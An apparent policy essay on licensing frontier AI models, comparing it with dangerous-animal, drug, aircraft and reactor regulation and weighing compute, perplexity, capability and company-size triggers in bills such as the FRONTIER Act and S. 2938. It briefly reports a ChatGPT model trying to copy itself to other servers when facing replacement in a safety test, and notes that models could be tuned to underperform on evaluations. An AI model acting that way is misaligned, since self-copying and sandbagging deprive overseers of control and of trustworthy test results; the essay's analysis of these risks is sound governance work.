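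AI models have no equivalent of a species. The nearest thing is size, which has been a poor guide to capability from one year to the next. Certified Safe points out that Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and that by late 2023 a model with only 7 billion did better on a widely used multiple-choice exam. On the same exam, a model from before 2020 scored 32%, when guessing would have scored 25%. By 2024 the best model scored 90%, about the same as human specialists answering questions in their own fields. An official's 2019 judgement of the danger of "large language models" as a class would have been badly out of date within five years.

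The authority has to test each new model. Guha and colleagues think such testing is exceptionally hard without knowing what the model is for. Crash tests work because engineers know how cars crash and can imitate those crashes. General-purpose models are "taskless", as many researchers put it, so there is no normal use to imitate.

A licensing authority could test a model for a short list of severe dangers, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems without human help, rather than for everything its customers might try. This is more manageable, though the results can still be hard to interpret. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked students without scientific training to see whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and explained how to produce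 them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues replied that they could find substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Models have improved enormously since then, but the authority's tests still need to measure how much a model adds to what a person could do with other sources.

A model's test scores can also be misleading. A model may score well because its training data included the answers, and Guha and colleagues warn that a developer trying to avoid regulation could adjust a model to fail a test while keeping the underlying ability. An alarming result is therefore much stronger evidence than a reassuring one. Testers who get a model to produce working instructions for a weapon have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may be unable to do it or they may have lacked the time or tools to succeed.

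The third premise is false if the authority relies on a model's kind, and partly true if it relies on tests. Tests are still enough for an authority to refuse some dangerous models, but they are a weak basis for certifying that the others are safe.

### Cages and data centres

A data centre is in some ways a better enclosure for an AI model than most tigers have. It has guards and locked doors, and its AI chips use so much electricity that it is hard to hide. The developer can also switch the model off more easily than a keeper can sedate a tiger.

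Physical security contains an AI model less completely than a cage contains a tiger, because a data centre is built to give people access to the model. The model can write malicious code for a customer in another country without its weights leaving the building. Containing it therefore also requires software that limits which systems it can reach, and checks on who is using it and for what.

The model's weights may also be stolen. Certified Safe cites RAND research that found developers' security insufficient and found that even large investments might not stop the most capable states. A licence required only at release would come too late to prevent an earlier theft.

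Stone and Stone also mention reports that a ChatGPT model tried to copy itself to other servers when it appeared that its developer would replace it. This happened in a safety test, and the model did not escape. Such an escape could be harder to notice than a tiger's, because the original model could still be running in the data centre as usual.

The Burmese pythons of the Florida Everglades are a closer comparison for model weights that have left their developer's control. Pet owners most likely introduced the pythons by releasing a fairly small number before 1985. One study found that raccoon and opossum numbers there have since fallen by 99%. Florida now pays contracted hunters an hourly wage, plus $50 for a python over four feet long, more for each extra foot, and $200 for an active nest. Even so, Stone and Stone think the state is losing. A permit system that kept every later python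 caged would have done nothing about the ones already breeding.

Leaked weights need chips to run, which limits their use. Someone with a few computers cannot run a frontier model on the scale that its developer can, and governments can track large chip purchases more easily than files. This limit weakens as developers get similar performance from smaller models. Although it does not undo the leak, it may delay the harm long enough for defenders to prepare.

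### Who answers for the model

Before release, the fifth premise is fairly easy to satisfy. Training each of the most capable models cost over $100 million in 2024, according to Certified Safe, so few companies could do it and officials would know where to find them. Each company has an address, assets and lawyers, which some keepers of exotic pets lack.

After a model is released, there may be several parties who could be held responsible for its misuse. One company trains the model, another rents out the chips, a third fine-tunes the model, and a fourth builds the result into a product that a member of the public then misuses. Legislators can assign duties to each of them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, can make a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system responsible for it as if that company were the original provider.

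Under British animal law, a keeper whose dangerous animal escapes remains its keeper until somebody else takes possession of it. If the same rule applied to leaked model weights, the developer would stop being responsible for the leaked copy almost immediately, because whoever downloaded it would become its keeper. The authority might not know who that person was. A legislature that wanted developers to guard their weights would have to make them responsible for the theft as well as for the model in their possession.

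### What the animal comparison was meant to prove

People compared robots to animals long before anyone proposed licensing frontier models, mostly to settle who should pay for damage. In 2009 Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed a framework called "robots as animals". The law can hold an owner liable when a horse bolts through a market, even if the owner is an excellent trainer. Schaerer and colleagues argued that the owner of a partly autonomous machine should likewise be liable for supervising it negligently. In a paper the following year, Kelley and colleagues separated dangerous robots from safe ones and suggested that bans or restrictions might suit the dangerous ones, as they do dangerous dogs. That brings the framework closer to licensing, but it depends on someone already being able to tell which robots are dangerous.

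Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio objected in 2018 that comparing robots to animals was misleading. They argued that humans build robots, write their instructions and fully understand their circuits, whereas an animal's trainer works with a creature that comes from nature. They agreed that owners and manufacturers should be liable, but their reason was that robots are manufactured products that can be unpredictable.

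*Are robots like animals?* (2019), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, argues that this is unconvincing. Teams assemble robots from parts and software that other people made, so perhaps nobody fully understands the result, and some of the software is opaque to everyone. Breeders have also shaped domestic animals for generations. Knowledge doesn't automatically create responsibility either, since scientists have mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and nobody blames them for what the worm does.

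The blog has the stronger argument about knowledge, and frontier models strengthen its case, because a developer can read every weight in its model and still not be able to predict what the model will do. But Johnson and Verdicchio were right that being the maker matters, and it matters more for licensing than for liability. An AI authority can tell a developer to change its model, while a council cannot ask a keeper to redesign a tiger, so the developer is more like an aircraft manufacturer than a zookeeper.

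More recent writers have moved from horses to wild animals and explosives, for which the law often imposes strict liability, meaning that the owner pays for the harm even after taking reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Analogues* gives the example of a farmer's pet wolf that has always been tame until it kills a neighbour's chickens. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares developing frontier AI to keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) argues for strict liability on the grounds that even the developers do not know what their systems can do.

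These arguments could all be correct without supporting a licence. A court deciding who pays for the chickens only needs to know whose wolf it was and what it did. The court does not have to predict the attack or decide how many wolves the farmer may keep. Uncertainty about what a model can do helps the case for strict liability, since it is a reason to make the developer carry the risk. But the same uncertainty is an obstacle for a licensing authority, which has to decide before anything has happened.

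Stone and Stone propose licences, though their main concern is abandoned robots. They imagine a self-driving taxi that keeps working after its owner has died or gone out of business, leaving nobody to sue. They suggest licensing the inventor, the invention, the manufacturer (or "breeder"), whoever imports or keeps a high-risk machine, and each individual machine, which would carry a tag. The licence fee could go into a fund that pays a bounty to anyone who captures an abandoned robot. An owner might have to prove control by giving the machine an instruction that it must carry out within a set time.

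Tags and bounties suit a taxi because it is a single physical object. They would not work for model weights, since anyone who copied the weights could remove the tag, and a bounty hunter who deleted one copy would not know how many were left. The test of control is more useful. A developer that hosts its own model could show at any time that it can shut down every running copy, but it would fail the test if the weights were on strangers' computers.

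### Drugs, aircraft and reactors as better models

Drugs, aircraft and reactors resemble AI models more closely than tigers do, because a company designs the product and can change it before approval. All three also have mature licensing systems, and advocates of AI licensing have borrowed most from those for drugs and aircraft.

Drug approval fits some of the difficult features of AI. Nobody can tell from a new compound's family exactly what it will do to people, so the company has to test it. One approval covers an unlimited number of identical pills. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) emphasises another advantage, that a drug company cannot sell anything until it has produced the evidence. Large technology companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business, but a company with no product on the market has a strong reason to satisfy the regulator. Although the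 institute wants stronger regulation of AI, it presents the FDA as a source of lessons and not as a system to copy.

The statistics of drug trials carry over less well. If a model passes all of 3,000 independent safety tests, a standard rule of thumb gives testers 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3 divided by 3,000, or one in 1,000. That would often be reassuring for a drug, but at that rate a model that handles 100 million requests a day could fail up to 100,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and some users, unlike diseases, will deliberately search for requests that make the model fail.

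A drug also has stated uses, so the FDA can weigh its benefits against its risks for patients with one condition. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for general-purpose models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the US government's reviews of models in 2026 amount to an "FDA for AI" in practice, and objects that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. This criticism is fair, and it would also apply to any licensing law that didn't state its standard.

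Certified Safe draws mainly on aircraft approval and argues that the aircraft and AI industries develop products in much the same order. A company spends months and a great deal of money on a design and a prototype, tests the prototype, releases the product and keeps monitoring it. An authority can therefore place its checks between existing stages. The proposal's central document is the certification basis, a list of specific requirements that the model must meet. The developer then plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.

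Aviation regulators can list all the requirements an aircraft must meet because they have learned from many decades of flights and crashes, and the physics of wings does not change. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which Certified Safe cites, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubt that anyone can do the same for frontier AI, because the risks are so new. Certified Safe accepts that this may be the most troubling problem for its own scheme, and adds that even with a complete list, developers would struggle to design experiments that prove a model meets each requirement. It recommends that officials start specifying the requirements early and that researchers improve the tests.

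This doubt is serious, but it does not make the list useless, because an incomplete list can still stop a model that fails an item on it. The danger is that officials and customers will treat a model that passes every item as safe in general. A licence that stated which dangers the authority had tested for, and how, would be less misleading than a certificate of safety.

Reactor licensing is a useful precedent mainly for the period before a model is finished. An AI authority could review a large training run in advance, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews a reactor before it starts up. Certified Safe would require a training authorisation. To get one, the developer would have to describe the planned model, estimate how its capabilities will progress and verify its security measures.

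The comparison weakens once training ends. Someone who steals a model's weights has the working product, while someone who steals the plans for a reactor still has to build it and obtain nuclear fuel, which is scarce and closely guarded. Henson proposes an umbrella scheme for AI based on a different part of nuclear law, the Price-Anderson Act, under which reactor operators buy insurance and the industry shares the cost of larger accidents. Her scheme would compensate victims but would not determine which models developers may release.

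### What carries over

For a model that stays on its developer's machines, a workable licence would look most like an aircraft design approval. One approval would cover every identical copy, the developer would need further approval for major changes, and the authority could suspend the model's use if new evidence turned up. The licence would also take staged release to growing numbers of users and prompt reports of harm from drug law, and a security review before training starts from reactor licensing. The law on dangerous animals is less useful as a guide because its lists of species, limits on numbers and inspections of premises all depend on animals being familiar, countable and in one place.

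After an open-weight release, the authority could no longer require further approvals or withdraw the model from use, so it would have only one chance to get the decision right. It would be approving the original and, in effect, any version that a skilled outsider could make from it. Before deciding, the authority would itself have to fine-tune the model, remove the safeguards and test the result.

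## Which models would need a licence

Most AI models, such as spam filters, would not need a licence, so a licensing law needs a trigger, meaning a test that determines which models it covers. Legislators and officials have tried three kinds of trigger, based on the computing power used to train the model, what the model can do, and how large its developer is.

The most detailed recent drafting is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would license only the independent organisations that would check the largest developers, and developers would not need approval for their models. But the bill defines which models and companies it covers, and a licensing law could borrow those definitions. It has co-sponsors from both parties and has not gone beyond introduction, according to PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary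 by a service that tracks legislation.

### Counting operations

Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those count in this calculation.

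Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is well over the 10^25 at which the European Union's AI Act adds duties for general-purpose models, but about a third of the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26, the developer would need to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

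The FRONTIER Act also counts operations used after the original training run, including for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. If the developer in the example used another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.06 × 10^26 and the bill would cover the model. The bill is less clear about developers who modify someone else's model. If a start-up lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the original run seems to count towards the total, which could make the start-up a "frontier developer".

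Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise harder questions about how to count the computing used to generate artificial training data, runs that crash and restart from an earlier point, and models that keep learning after release. A legislature could answer each of these, but developers just under the threshold would have good reason to prefer the answers that kept them there, and officials would have to audit their training to check whether they had crossed it.

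Compute still has a big advantage because a developer can calculate it before training, when there is no model to test. A compute threshold could therefore trigger the need for a licence to train as well as a licence to release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute as a first filter. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the authority, and the model would be tested to help decide which precautions were appropriate. Most of the evidence against compute thresholds is against using them for more than this, though some of it also weakens the case for using them as a filter.

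### What a fixed threshold misses

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this on 4 December, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A licensing law with a threshold of 10^26 would have let Anthropic release most of that year's models without a licence. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had also left an incident involving Hugging Face, the AI model host, outside the rules.

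Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 training operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier models. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of them.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Other estimates run from threefold to sixtyfold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The differences compound quickly for an ability that takes 10^26 operations today:

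| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to review the threshold at least every two years. After two years, at the middle rate, a developer could match the original model with less than 3% of the threshold. Yet the bill lets the department only raise the threshold, even though the same clause requires officials to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. The European Commission, by contrast, can update the AI Act's threshold and add new benchmarks without full approval from the European Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains.

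Training compute has also become a weaker guide to ability because developers now rely on other methods too. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more capable models would come from ever larger runs of pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI had already released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. That same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, was almost certainly under that threshold, although it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The following year, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according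 to Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

A model like o1 usually does better on hard problems when it reasons for longer, which takes more computing each time somebody uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing compute thresholds and found that none attaches a duty to this kind of computing.

Meanwhile, the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and puts the fall at about 47% a quarter since 2023. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025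 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

These are prices for running a model, so they can't be converted directly into a training threshold. They matter for licensing because users can spend the savings on longer reasoning or more copies. If a model under the threshold needed $1,000 of computing per attempt to break into a certain kind of system, few criminals would try. A year later, at the average rate of decline, the same result would cost about $77.

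### What a lower threshold sweeps in

Lowering the threshold is the simple remedy, but it would cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Developers have since got better results from smaller training runs, so the forecast may be too high. Epoch AI also made projections and concluded that regulators would have to either handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

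As computing gets cheaper and budgets grow, ordinary models cross the threshold, while better algorithms allow dangerous models to stay below it. Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models but also more of the dangerous ones. To keep up with efficiency gains of sixfold a year, an authority would have to cut a threshold of 10^26 to under 3 × 10^24 within two years, which would cover every model in Kumar and Manning's forecast and many smaller ones. Officials could probably cope with a few hundred notifications, but a few hundred full licence reviews, mostly of models well behind the frontier, would be a poor use of the small number of people who can do them.

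### Measuring the raw model

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different technical measure: developers could agree on limits based partly on perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts the next token in material it hasn't seen, and it is tested before the model is trained in how to behave. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code for the test. On OpenAI's scale, also called pretraining loss, lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and at about 0.76 OpenAI's models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics.

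Pachocki meant this as a limit that companies would adopt themselves, but a law could use it as a trigger. It would solve the efficiency problem, at least for pretraining, because the loss falls whether a developer uses more computing or better algorithms. Its weakness is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer pointed out in reply (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

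| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A threshold of 0.89 would have required a licence for GPT-4.5 but not for o3, the more capable model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies' scores are hard to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data.

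### Testing for dangerous abilities

An authority could test what a model can do, regardless of how the developer made it. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 takes this approach. Several agencies are to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order says that it creates no licensing requirement, so a designation leads only to a voluntary review.

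A test like this would cover a small, efficient model that is good at hacking, but not an enormous one that isn't. Because the benchmark is secret, developers can't easily train a model to do badly on it. But they also can't work out for themselves whether a model is over the threshold, and outsiders can't check that officials treat every company alike. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so if a licensing law used it as its sole trigger, a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would need no licence.

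The result also depends on how the tests are run. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing use in a test changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A model could therefore fall below the threshold with a small computing budget and above it with a large one. A licensing law would need to state the budget, or at least tell officials to use as much computing as a serious attacker would. Officials would also have to replace the tests often. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that models score too well for the test to distinguish between them. It therefore makes sense to leave the choice of benchmark to an agency, as the order does, rather than fix it in the statute.

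A capability trigger also can't be used to decide who needs a licence to train a model, unless officials test the model at intervals during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. An authority could reduce this incentive by running the tests itself, but it would then need another rule for choosing which models to test, most obviously one based on compute.

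### The size of the developer

The FRONTIER Act combines its compute threshold with two tests of company size. Both cover the previous 36 months and include the company's affiliates, so a developer can't avoid them just by dividing its spending among subsidiaries.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report serious safety incidents |
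| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; file a disclosure statement |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed independent organisation to assess its handling of catastrophic risk |

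The tiers put the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them, but a company's size matters only once it crosses the compute threshold. A company that spent $20 billion but kept every model under 10^26 operations would have no duties under these tiers. Anthropic presumably has at least one model above the threshold, which would make it a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish reports for its models below the threshold.

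The revenue test creates another gap. A laboratory that had raised and spent $20 billion without selling anything would stay in the lowest tier, even if it used a powerful model internally every day. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would avoid this because it has no revenue test. It covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

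### Modified and distilled models

A law that covers a model also has to define how much the developer can change before the model counts as a new one. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting users fine-tune the model in a new way, releasing its weights, and adding a new feature. The developer must publish a new report before or at the same time as such a change.

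Counting changes in deployment is sensible because new tools can make an approved model more capable. But the definition is somewhat circular, since a change is substantial if it calls for a risk assessment, and the developer may need a risk assessment to find out whether it does. The definition also doesn't clearly cover changes to the weights. Suppose further reinforcement learning makes a model far better at hacking, and the developer offers the updated version through the same chat window under the same name. Officials would have to argue either that this is a change in deployment or that the model is "new", a word the bill doesn't define. The Commerce Department would have 180 days from enactment to write more detailed criteria.

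ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, proposes a licensing scheme in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 operations. Companies building applications on a licensed model would need a second licence, which would also cover modifications. Approval would be automatic if an application was substantially similar to one the regulator had already licensed, with no significant gain in capability. That would spare officials from reading thousands of near-identical forms, but someone would still have to measure the gain in capability, and the applicant would benefit from a low result.

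Distillation is harder to deal with than modification. A developer distils a model by training a second model to imitate its outputs. The second model has its own weights and often a different design, and it can come close to the original's abilities with far less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) therefore lists distillation among the ways a capable model can stay under a compute threshold. Fine-tuning an existing model takes even less compute, typically under 1% of the amount used for the original pretraining.

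The FRONTIER Act addresses distilled models only in its provision on emergency orders. If the commerce secretary issues an emergency order against a model, the order also covers later models that learned "in substantial part" from its outputs, weights or internal workings. The order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so it wouldn't cover a rival that had quietly collected a million answers through the public interface. Outside an emergency, a distilled model under 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model under the Act.

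A capability test suits distilled models better than a rule that adds the original model's training compute to theirs. If a distilled model scores close to the licensed one on the dangerous tasks, it should need a licence too, whoever made it and however little computing they used. Adding the compute would catch the rival, but also a student project that used a few thousand answers from a chatbot. It could even catch models trained on ordinary internet text, much of which now comes from AI models.

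### Models or companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan think much of this trouble comes from trying to regulate models, and they would regulate large developers instead. (They wrote their paper before Ball joined the White House science office.) In 2025 they counted five to ten American companies at the frontier, and they expected that list to change much more slowly than the companies' products. Legislators could read a company's spending figures even if they couldn't judge a new training method, and a high spending threshold would exempt start-ups.

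They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might connect a very capable agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology to a weak model that has it. It might run hundreds of small models as a team. An official reviewing a single model would probably miss all of this.

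They compare AI developers to banks. What a drug manufacturer does after shipping a product doesn't usually make that product riskier, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. AI services are more like financial products in this respect, because their safety depends on how well the developer monitors and secures them from day to day. Regulating the company would also make it less important to define a "new" model. The developer would report on its models at regular intervals and whenever it made a major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

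But a duty on the whole company may not stop one dangerous release. A developer can follow a good safety framework, pass its audits and still misjudge a particular model. If the authority's only real sanction is to suspend the company's licence, blocking that model would mean shutting down every product the company sells, including those that hospitals and businesses rely on. Officials would be very reluctant to do that. An authority that licenses each model can refuse one without affecting the others. This matters most for open-weight releases, which nobody can undo. The FRONTIER Act puts most of its duties on companies, but its emergency orders target particular models.

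Ball and Ramakrishnan could accept much of this. They argue mainly about who the law should cover and leave open what it should require, even oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants. A statute could cover companies based on their spending and still make them get approval for each major release. It would again have to define what counts as a new release, although Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of a substantial gain in capability or risk is better than counting changed weights.

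Their proposal is weakest if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. Rules for the largest developers won't be enough then, and they say they have no very good answer. This is more than a remote worry, because at a sixfold efficiency gain each year, work that needs $1 billion of computing now would need about $28 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

### Mixed designs

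Few recent proposals rely on one trigger. The final version of SB 1047 applied only to models that met both a threshold of 10^26 operations and one of $100 million in training costs, so that it wouldn't cover more and more cheap models as computing prices fell. Anthropic's recommendation combines a lower compute threshold with a test of company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a version in which training a single model above 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the law, including its work unrelated to that model. This version has most of the advantages of regulating companies, but because it keeps the compute threshold, it would still miss efficient models that fall below it.

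ControlAI would combine its compute threshold with benchmarks of general intelligence, and would ban some abilities even in models below the threshold. One of these bans covers AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, it would already apply to OpenAI, since Pachocki says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's 2026 models. Kaplan favours a mix of measures, including benchmarks after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI is speeding up AI research.

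Three hypothetical models show why a mixture of criteria is attractive. The first, from a large developer, took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train and is excellent at hacking. The second, from the same developer, took 2 × 10^26 operations and is poor at hacking. The third, a start-up's distilled model, took 10^24 operations and hacks nearly as well as the first.

| Trigger | Efficient model, large developer | Big but mediocre model, large developer | Distilled model, start-up |
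|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | No | Yes | No |
| 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyber benchmark | Yes | No | Yes |
| $1 billion of annual AI spending | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the cyber benchmark identifies the two models that are good at hacking, but somebody has to run it first. A law could use the triggers that are easier to check to decide which models to test. Developers above a spending threshold would notify the authority of every training run over 10^25 operations and of any smaller model they thought unusually capable, and the authority would require a licence for those that scored above a set level in its tests. For other developers, the licence requirement would depend on the test result alone. The start-up's model would then need a licence in principle, but the authority would have to find out about it some other way, because the model would not meet any of the other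 triggers.

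## What happens between application and decision

Suppose a large developer plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A licensing law could require the developer to get permission at up to four points: before training the model, before its own staff use it, before releasing it, and after substantially modifying it. For each point, the law must specify what the developer submits, who reviews it, what standard applies, how long the review may take, and what happens if officials miss the deadline.

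American proposals differ in where they start. ControlAI and *Certified Safe* would both require permission to train. Three bills in Congress would let training go ahead and deal mainly with release:

- The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, is a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal.
- The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) was a bill by Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues. It lapsed about two weeks after they introduced it, when that Congress ended.
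- The American AI Security Act is a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

### Permission to train

ControlAI would require the developer to submit a detailed plan for managing the model's risks, including how it would shut the model down if it proved too dangerous. An independent bipartisan commission would run the scheme. The data centre would need its own licence if it ran at more than 10^17 operations a second, and it would have to track its hardware and check who its customers were. Training this model at that speed would take about 63 years, so any data centre that could train it in a few months would be far above the threshold. A developer that did not apply for a licence would still have to find a data centre willing to risk losing its own.

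*Certified Safe* describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, in which a board of officials and independent experts would decide on each application. In the most unusual part of the application, the developer would have to predict the benchmark scores of each checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model saved during training. The developer would also have to give a range for each score and justify the figures. Officials would use the predictions to decide how much security the training run needs.

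Suppose the developer predicts a score of 60% to 65% halfway through training, but the model scores 75%. The developer would have to revise its later predictions, and if it now expected a much more capable model, it would have to tighten security. If the model matched the best existing models after only a third of its training and was still improving quickly, the board could halt the run. If the developer instead predicted too high, it would have to pay for precautions it didn't need.

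This arrangement would show early whether the developer understands what it is making. But it works only if dangerous abilities show up in the benchmark scores, and *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the methods for predicting scores may not reveal abilities that appear suddenly.

Neither proposal sets a deadline for officials to decide. If they did nothing, the developer could not start training.

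### Use inside the company

*Certified Safe* would treat internal use as deployment that needs approval, though a model for trusted employees might face fewer requirements on matters such as bias. The two Senate bills would not require approval for internal use, because both define deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore use an untested model for its own research and engineering indefinitely.

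*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a mostly admiring post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, criticises S. 2938 over when the government would get information. It argues that the government should get information before training and before internal use, because a superintelligent system could be dangerous before its developer releases it.

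S. 2938 may give officials slightly more power than the post suggests. Developers must hand over material on request, and the bill counts a company as a developer once it has taken steps to start a qualifying training run. The Department of Energy could therefore probably ask for the weights of a model still in development. But officials would have to know that the model existed, and the bill doesn't separately require developers to announce one.

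An internal gate would require different evidence from a release gate. A company's engineers are less likely than the public to ask the model for help with a weapon, but they may connect it to the company's code and security systems and use it to help train its successor. The application would mostly need to describe what the model can reach, who watches it, and how quickly they can shut it down. A long wait could set the developer back more at this stage than at release, since its researchers would have to work without the model.

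### Permission to release

S. 2938 forbids anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they comply with a federal evaluation programme, and fines start at $1 million a day. This resembles licensing, but developers comply by taking part in the programme and giving the Department of Energy whatever it needs to run it, which may include the code, training data and weights. The department then offers classified tests, including attempts by skilled attackers to get past the model's safeguards, and gives the developer a formal report on the risks.

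The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not make release depend on what the report finds, so a developer that had cooperated could release a model the day after it failed every test. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests, so officials could not delay a release simply by being slow. They might argue that a developer that releases a model halfway through testing has not "participated", a term the bill does not define. With fines of that size, a cautious company might wait rather than risk losing in court.

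The bill is better understood as a way to gather evidence for a later licensing law. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, including any licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Under Romney's bill, a developer would have tested its own model using an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department, then sent in the results. The evaluation would compare the model with what a person could do without access to a frontier model. This answers the objection that a chatbot's advice on pathogens may add little to what is already on Wikipedia. The office could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit deployment if it found "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

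A developer refused permission would get an explanation and could ask for another review, which would also take up to 90 days. It could also appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who would have a further 90 days to decide. If the office took five days to announce each of its results, a developer that went through both reviews and then the appeal could wait 280 days. But the bill banned deployment only of models that the office had prohibited. It had no clause requiring the developer to wait during the first review, although the Commerce Secretary could perhaps have added one by regulation.

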